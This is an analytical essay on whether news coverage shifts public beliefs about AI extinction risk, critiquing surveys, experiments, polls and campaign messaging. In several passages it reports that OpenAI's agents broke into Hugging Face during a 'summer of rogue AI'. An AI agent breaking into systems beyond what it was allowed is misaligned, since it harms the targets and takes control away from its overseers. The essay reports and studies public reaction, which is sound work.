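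But Hashim's newsletter shows why people raise the objection. In 2024 he reported on the lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He also worked on an article about misleading claims by two prominent opponents of the bill, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Meanwhile, Weiss-Blatt was telling *Ars Technica* that the people seeking power were the "AI doomers" behind the bill. Hashim's reporting may have been accurate, and false claims about a bill are worth exposing. But readers would still want to know that he also worked for an organisation with a view on how seriously to take AI, just as Weiss-Blatt's readers would want to know about the Abundance Institute.

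A newspaper can disclose that a foundation pays a reporter's salary, much as the *Los Angeles Times* disclosed its letter writer's robot company. One line at the end of the article is enough, and the newspaper can also state there whether the foundation saw the article before publication. Readers still won't know which stories the reporter decided not to pitch.

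## Does news coverage change what people believe about AI risk?

Donors who pay for AI reporting, volunteers who write to newspapers and critics who complain about "AI panic" all assume that coverage changes minds. Some evidence supports this. In small studies, people who have just read or watched something about extinction risk usually rate the danger higher than they did a few minutes earlier. But most of those studies had no comparison group, several of the people who ran them wanted the public to worry more, and none checked whether the effect lasted even a week.

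### Before and after a news item

The Existential Risk Observatory is a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public more aware of extinction risk. In December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, it tested whether articles and videos raise that awareness. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten online surveys of 50 people each, with participants from the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. Then they read an article or watched a video and answered the same questions again. The items included a 500-word explainer from Vox, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings and two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

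On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, though this ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The 40% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out anyone who moved AI down the list. Suppose an article had no effect, but 10% of participants moved AI up at random and another 10% moved it down. The Observatory would still have reported that the article raised awareness in 10% of people. The rise of 6.8 percentage points in the average estimate is a better measure, since decreases count against it. Participants may also have listed AI only because they had just read an article about AI and extinction.

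In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items, again with 50 people per item. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
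| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | In between | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that coverage works better when it comes from outlets people trust. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. That is plausible, but the article by Barten and Yampolskiy appeared in a trusted magazine and raised estimates no more than the Fox News article did. (Barten runs the Observatory, so it deserves some credit for publishing that result.)

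With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 30% is 11 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 41 points, and even that overstates the evidence for a real difference, because the best and worst of seven items will usually look quite different by luck alone. The items also differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference mattered. When the CNN video did well in the first study, one forum user credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, a very good speaker.

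### When readers also see the counterarguments

AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, has also tested written arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran mostly out of curiosity. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate.

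Of the 40 participants in the first poll, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually suspected that the counterarguments they had listed under each argument were causing the drop. When they removed these, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The average estimate rose by 1.3 points.

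This result may apply to news coverage, because news reports usually quote a sceptic. An article that gives the sceptic the last word might leave readers less worried than they were before. But 40 people is a very small sample, and Grace and Young didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so the polls may have differed in other ways.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. It was framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI could contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but third for how compelling people found it. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. Only about 45 people read each text, so the exact rankings don't mean much.

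How people entered their answers also affected the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because a button marked "<1%" made a very low estimate seem reasonable. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

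### An explainer and a book talk

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got much more encouraging results from a pilot study. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes. Twenty were friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned.

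One text explained superintelligence with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire adults to run it. After reading it, 13 of 25 participants (52%) said they were moderately or much more concerned.

Wilson didn't measure readers' concern beforehand. He asked them afterwards how the text had affected them, a question that encourages people to report more concern. His random assignment allows him to compare the texts with each other, but not with reading nothing, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. He also reports a "moderate" effect on concern, but he misread Cohen's f, which in his analysis measures how much the four texts differed from each other. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

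The audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 heard much more about AI risk. Soares summarised the case for extinction risk for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched survey answers from before and after the talk for 89 of them.

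Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The paper's abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the talk seem about three times as persuasive as the change in the average does, because participants chose from seven broad bands and the median can only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next.

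The talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections. However, they asked participants about prior knowledge only after the talk, and someone who found it eye-opening may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

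### What else could have raised the answers?

A comparison group would answer the same questions twice, with an unrelated article in between. If its estimates also rose, answering twice would explain part of the effect. This is a real possibility because many people have never thought about the probability of human extinction, and their first answer may be little more than a guess. AI Impacts' text about music is the closest thing to a comparison in these studies, and people responded to it much as they did to the real arguments.

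Participants can also guess what a researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. If a survey asks about AI and extinction before and after showing an alarming article on the subject, most people can work out which way their answer is supposed to move. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, although the survey was anonymous. But guessing the researcher's aim can't explain everything, because AI Impacts' participants had the same clues and 15% of them still moved in the opposite direction.

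All the participants answered soon after the item or talk ended. The Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it didn't follow up its own participants. If half of its effect lasted, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4. Someone who reads a story about AI will also see dozens of other stories that week, some of which will make AI sound useful or silly.

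The participants also differ from ordinary news audiences. The people at Harvard had chosen to come, and 93% of them already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. The people on Prolific hadn't chosen their article, but they were being paid, which gave them a reason to finish it. At home, many would have scrolled past it. A forum user warned the Observatory that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

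### Experiments with random assignment

Random assignment solves some of these problems. If chance alone decides who reads which version of a text, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the text. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, about one in eight of which used survey experiments. Hardly any of them dealt with human-level AI, and the review did not systematically look for studies of superintelligence.

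The most relevant experiment in the review tested whether a sentence about AI's benefits or dangers changes support for the technology. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. A quarter then read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another quarter read that some say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a comparison group read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 to 4.

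| Sentence | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Alarming | 2.41 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but they are tiny. Neither the group that read the hopeful sentence nor the group that read the alarming one differed statistically significantly from the comparison group, though they did differ from each other. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive of AI about 55% of the time. Biały and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the risk message reduced support.

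Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of a Terminator and Ultron, the evil robot in an *Avengers* film. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves. But support was lowest (2.22) among participants who saw them with the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful one. So the film stills that AI researchers complain about may do little harm in a calm report and somewhat more in an alarming one.

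The researchers point out that one sentence is a weak treatment and that whole articles might have more effect. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a German experiment in which 1,150 people each read a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The article was randomly chosen to be favourable or unfavourable, and to be about safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. People who read different versions rated the risks, benefits and value of such robots differently. Nobody read a neutral article, so the experiment can't show whether favourable articles reassured people or unfavourable ones frightened them.

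Factory robots are also a very different subject from human extinction, as are the subjects of much of the other research in the review. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 1,035 American participants tweets about AI image generators, including outraged ones from artists. They also found that people who followed technology news were more likely to support AI art and more likely to think that it would take jobs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that coverage can go with both enthusiasm and worry in the same person.

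Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest to answering the question about extinction coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found reading about extinction risk increased people's concern about catastrophe. This makes it more likely that the before-and-after surveys showed the correct direction of the effect, though not necessarily its size.

### From 7% to 34%

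Since 2022 the Observatory has also asked Americans one of its questions without showing them anything first. Respondents list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The Observatory counts them as aware of the risk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far. The intervals below assume 300 people took part each time.

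| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 |

The last interval is wide because the sample is small. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For 24% of 300 people that is about 2.5 points, and for 34% it is about 2.7. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, either side of the 10-point difference.

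The share has almost certainly risen among the kind of people who take these surveys, since the total increase from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance. The Observatory's claim that the curve is "steepening", which it calls speculative, is much less certain. The share rose 9 points in the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, or about 4.5 points every ten months. The latest rise took ten months at most, and its interval starts at 3 points, so the earlier pace may have continued.

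The Observatory's report on the first two surveys calls the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% "a growth of 178 percent", but the later figure is 178% of the earlier one, so the growth was 78%.

The intervals account only for chance variation in who was sampled, and they assume a random sample of Americans, whereas Prolific's members are volunteers. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey, noticed that some of them don't take every question seriously. He doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself but puts more trust in the trend, which is reasonable if the same kinds of people join Prolific every year and answer with the same care.

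Political differences may also have distorted the trend. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If Prolific still has too many liberals, the Observatory's surveys will tend to exaggerate the national change. Nobody can calculate by how much, because YouGov asked about concern and the Observatory asked for a list.

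Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, provides some independent evidence about the level. In the summer of 2024 it put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. The Observatory's American figure for AI was 15% in April 2024.

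When people can list only three worries, AI can make the list because they worry more about it or because they worry less about something else. Rethink Priorities was surprised to find that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, and wondered whether this was because fewer of them had listed climate change. Similarly, some Americans who would have written "pandemic" in 2022 may have had room for another worry by 2026.

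### Was it the coverage or the events?

Otto attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to a summer of rogue AI, "paired with much media attention". His surveys can't show how much each contributed. Between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers resigned with warnings and far more stories about AI appeared. People also used AI more at work and could see that it was improving. Any one of these changes would probably have raised the share of people naming AI.

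The same problem affects the earlier surveys, which began just after ChatGPT came out. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, two people independently sorted 400 news sentences about AI and danger. Before ChatGPT's release, about a third of the sentences presented AI as the source of the danger rather than, for example, as protection against it. Afterwards, about two thirds did. The tone of the news and the technology changed together, so a survey taken before and after can't show which one changed people's minds.

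In one sense, coverage must have mattered, because almost nobody experienced the Hugging Face break-in personally, and most people can only have heard about it from the news, social media or somebody who had seen it there. It is harder to tell whether different coverage of the same events would have led to different beliefs. A study could test this by surveying people before and after a story ran, both in towns whose local station ran it and in similar towns whose station didn't. None of the studies described here did that.

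Two results from 2026 suggest that coverage has a limited effect on what people believe. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, despite the Hugging Face attack and three weeks of extinction warnings in between. YouGov found no increase in concern among conservatives in three years, even though right-leaning outlets were somewhat more likely than left-leaning ones to mention existential risks when they reported on harm from AI. Perhaps conservatives discounted the stories they saw, or paid more attention to politicians who discounted them.

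### What larger polls found in September 2026

Pollsters who ask directly about extinction get much higher numbers than the Observatory's 34%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% somewhat concerned. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, just after the warnings by Coxon and Amodei. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

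Those three groups add up to 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described them in its subheading as "about two-thirds" who warn of "moderate risk". The number is close enough, but more than half of those people thought the risk was worse than moderate.

Polls that list AI as an answer and surveys that leave a blank space can give different results without either being wrong. In Britain, 17% of people picked AI when YouGov gave them a list of possible causes of extinction, nearly twice the 9% that Rethink Priorities estimated would think of it unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that the idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that it may occur to them but they keep quiet because it sounds silly. If the second explanation is right, serious news coverage could raise the Observatory's figure without making anyone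 more worried, by making people less embarrassed to write "AI".

When pollsters ask people to compare dangers, more say they are concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac found a split of 52% to 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults taken between 16 and 18 September, found the same order, although most people worried about both.

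It isn't clear how literally to take the most alarming answers. If 17% of American adults really thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, one might expect a protest in San Francisco to draw more than two dozen people. A reader of the AI Impacts polls, whose participants gave a median estimate of 11% before reading any arguments, also suspected that people state higher numbers than they believe. Wilson cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

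### Awareness, concern and understanding

Researchers and campaigners often use "awareness" for three different things, and coverage could easily increase one without the others. Someone is aware of extinction risk if they know that some people think AI could kill everyone. They are concerned if the risk worries them. They understand the argument if they can explain why anyone thinks AI might do this, whether or not they agree. A probability estimate is a fourth thing, because a person can think a disaster is quite likely without worrying about it.

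The Observatory's list measures whether AI is among the first dangers that come to mind, which is not quite the same as awareness. A sceptic such as Melanie Mitchell, who has certainly heard the argument, would be counted as unaware if she listed nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The Observatory would also count somebody as aware for writing "robots" after watching *The Terminator*. The measure is still useful, but a rise in it might mean that more people have heard of the risk or that more of those who had already heard of it have begun to take it seriously.

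| Study | Awareness | Likelihood or concern | Understanding of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 and 2023 | Partly, through the list | Estimated likelihood; concern in 2023 only | No |
| AI Impacts | No | Estimated likelihood | Asked people whether they understood |
| Wilson | No | Self-reported change in concern | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Asked what people had heard before | Estimated likelihood and priority | No |
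| Bingaman and colleagues | No | Support for AI | No |
| Observatory's repeated survey | Partly, through the list | No | No |
| September 2026 polls | No | Concern or perceived risk | No |

The obvious gap in this research is how well people understand the arguments. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, but people are poor judges of their own understanding, and several found the argument about music quite compelling. After talking with friends and family, Wilson became convinced that people are sceptical because they don't understand the risks. He may be right, but his survey didn't test this, and someone can understand the argument and still think it is wrong.

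A study for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, came closer by testing several definitions of AI on the public. The institute is an American nonprofit that researches how to explain social issues. Afterwards, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more likely to grasp that AI detects patterns in data, and less likely to think of it as conscious. That might help people see past fictional AIs like Skynet, but the study doesn't show whether they could follow an argument about loss of control.

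That wouldn't be difficult to test. After an interview like the one on KPBS, a researcher could ask listeners whether the people giving the warning think AI has to become conscious to be dangerous, whether they mean today's chatbots, and why a machine might resist being switched off. A comparison group could answer the same questions after hearing about something else. A listener who believed everything in the KPBS interview might well be more aware of the warning afterward, but would probably get the question about consciousness wrong.

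## Should the message lead with extinction or with harms people already see?

People who want stricter rules on AI disagree about what to tell the public first. Some campaigners start with jobs, children and fraud because voters already worry about them. Others think anyone who fears human extinction should say so plainly. Many researchers who study AI's current harms, like the ethicist on KPBS, want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from those harms.

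Several of the campaigners who recommend talking about jobs also want to prevent extinction, and think this is a better way to do it. Their disagreement with other campaigners therefore isn't mainly about how large the risk is.

### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for leading with familiar harms in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety nonprofit run by marketing veterans. They argue that politicians won't stand up to the AI industry unless voters push them, and that warnings of extinction are a poor way to motivate voters. They say people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger nobody has experienced. These claims draw on research on other subjects, and they concede that they have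 no direct experimental evidence that the findings apply to AI.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly drawn messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about extinction scored lowest.

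This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure how strong each one is. One theme would come last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, would get people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, and mental health did badly largely because of a single sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The paper's abstract puts extinction last "across all demographics", but extinction came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

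The Seismic Foundation had already surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Sixty-nine per cent of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In a later survey, Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment (Futurion, 2026).

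It is less clear what the foundation's research shows about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it for concern holding steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, cites it for concern falling from 67% to 36% in two years. Different survey questions could explain the discrepancy, but campaigners should check the wording before quoting either result.

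The same post describes a stronger test, a randomised trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. In it, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the highest-scoring harm, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The American test hadn't included the environment, so a campaigner who relied on it would have missed what may be the most effective subject.

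More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to act. But the post gives only an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign. The lab warned in its Manifund funding proposal for the experiment, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may not work outside one.

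The founder thinks they do, and compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. However, signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The people who signed were also protecting their own town, and some may not care what anyone does with AI elsewhere.

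People who believe in the danger don't necessarily act on it. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't prioritise AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did prioritise AI. So roughly two thirds of the voters who prioritise AI must have some other reason.

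That seems to favour talking about jobs, but worry about jobs hasn't made AI a priority either. In June, the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Some of them may have named the economy when pollsters asked for their top issues. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat.

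The choice of message probably matters less to a campaign that only needs people to approve of a policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of American adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 59% to 78% of likely voters favoured federal oversight, depending on which of eight wordings they saw. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the wordings, but its lowest figure is close to Annenberg's.

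People who approve of oversight may not support stopping superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against familiar harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. The forum post describes a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful posts Instagram had shown her. The resulting Online Safety Act came to cover much more than such posts, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But a law about what children see online doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their approach could stop at measures such as parental controls.

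In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, says that a popular movement that takes up everybody's concerns may end up dropping the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy, an organiser for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

### Saying it plainly

In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that job losses and AI-assisted terrorism are real problems, but they object when people who fear extinction talk about those problems instead. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that listeners notice when someone presses an argument they consider secondary, and conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. He also argues that the remedies differ, because a law against deepfakes would leave companies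 free to keep building more capable systems, and politicians won't stop a race to superintelligence if nobody tells them about it. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, there may be no time to start with easier subjects.

A listener can check the point about remedies against any proposed law, but testing the claim about trust requires a survey. An experiment could show people an appeal about jobs, reveal that the speaker's main fear is extinction, and then ask whether they still trust the speaker. None of the message tests described here did that. The claim also applies only to people who conceal their priorities, since someone who fears both job losses and extinction can honestly start with either.

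The evidence that blunt warnings are well received is mostly about influential people. Soares remembers a dinner where guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which Soares wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before the book came out, reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

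That is an impressive response, but Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Nobody sent the same seven people a book about job losses, so we don't know whether they would have responded as well to that. A retired general with an advance copy also has far more time to follow the argument than somebody watching the local news.

MIRI's president acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. He had advised the people who wrote SB 1047, the California AI bill, to say much more about extinction. When the governor vetoed it, one of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while he concluded that it had been too timid, because opponents had treated it as ordinary regulation of a growing industry. Both could interpret the veto as support for what they already thought.

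The forum post against leading with extinction contains a better example. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred members of parliament from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The founder thinks legislators and the public need different approaches. That may be right, but legislators who want to keep their seats still have to explain the policy to voters.

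Mitch Howe, who works on MIRI's communications team, objects to changing the subject for a different reason. In *Against the AI framing multiverse*, he describes the news as a book whose pages come from different stories. In one article AI is about to take every job, and in another, perhaps in the same paper on the same day, it is a useless scam. He had a language model pick out the assumptions in about 3,400 articles, posts and videos over six months, a method he calls crude. His answer is AI StopWatch, a news site with a single, openly declared frame, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction." The site may well be easier to follow than ordinary headlines. But a site only about jobs would be just as consistent, so Howe's argument supports keeping to one message, whichever it is.

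Blunt warnings may also radicalise some people. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. An account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer replies that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. One attack can't settle whether they do, but it did affect coverage. Howe recorded a modest rise in items treating extinction as a real concern, then a larger wave calling such concerns dangerous fearmongering or a way to hype the companies.

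### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is at least as old as the chatbot boom. Academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract people from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid scenarios are easy to talk about but don't necessarily pose the greatest risk. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes as typical of the critics.

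They argue that attention is scarce and that AI companies benefit when people focus on a machine nobody has built rather than on products already for sale. The people those products hurt often have little influence. Transformer mentions women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few of them work in AI safety, so the field could overlook them unintentionally.

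Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this question in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar throughout.

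Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
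|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If warnings about extinction made people care less about present harms, the last three rows should be negative. Only one number is negative, the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. That result alone would be a reason to take the complaint seriously, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall among Americans is probably small. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and the third study doesn't rule out a different reaction among Britons.

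Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. That is fair for individual readers' concern, at least in the few minutes after they read some headlines. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on superintelligence has no hearing left for mortgage algorithms, even if every member leaves more worried about both. Extinction warnings could therefore displace present harms from news coverage and legislative agendas even if they don't make readers less concerned about those harms.

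Researchers could test whether extinction crowds out other subjects by checking whether stories and hearings about bias or deepfakes become rarer when warnings of extinction surge, after allowing for other news. The count of articles from 27 countries gives the critics little support, since existential risk appeared in only 7% of those that reported harm from AI, up to October 2024. But the count can't show what editors would have run in place of the articles on existential risk.

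Google search data suggests that attention to one danger can even increase attention to another. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 as part of a much larger surge in searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, after staying near zero through years of extinction warnings. Search data is volatile, as they acknowledge, and people who look something up may do nothing else about it.

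Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, worries more about politics than about space. In *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, she argues that money from rival camps has polarised the field. As a result, she says, policymakers now embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. An experiment with headlines can't test her argument either.

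### Plain words and a real incident

The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends beginning with values everyone shares, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and asking what the other person already worries about. Someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control over their life, and the speaker can move from there to loss of control over AI. The centre still wants speakers to address extinction, and suggests saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment".

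That is sensible advice for anyone who wants listeners to understand. It is unknown whether following it also helps persuade them, because the message tests compared different subjects rather than different names for the same subject.

The centre also recommends pointing to real incidents, and there is some evidence for this. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script began with current problems, including jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe. The July version supported the section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the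 firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

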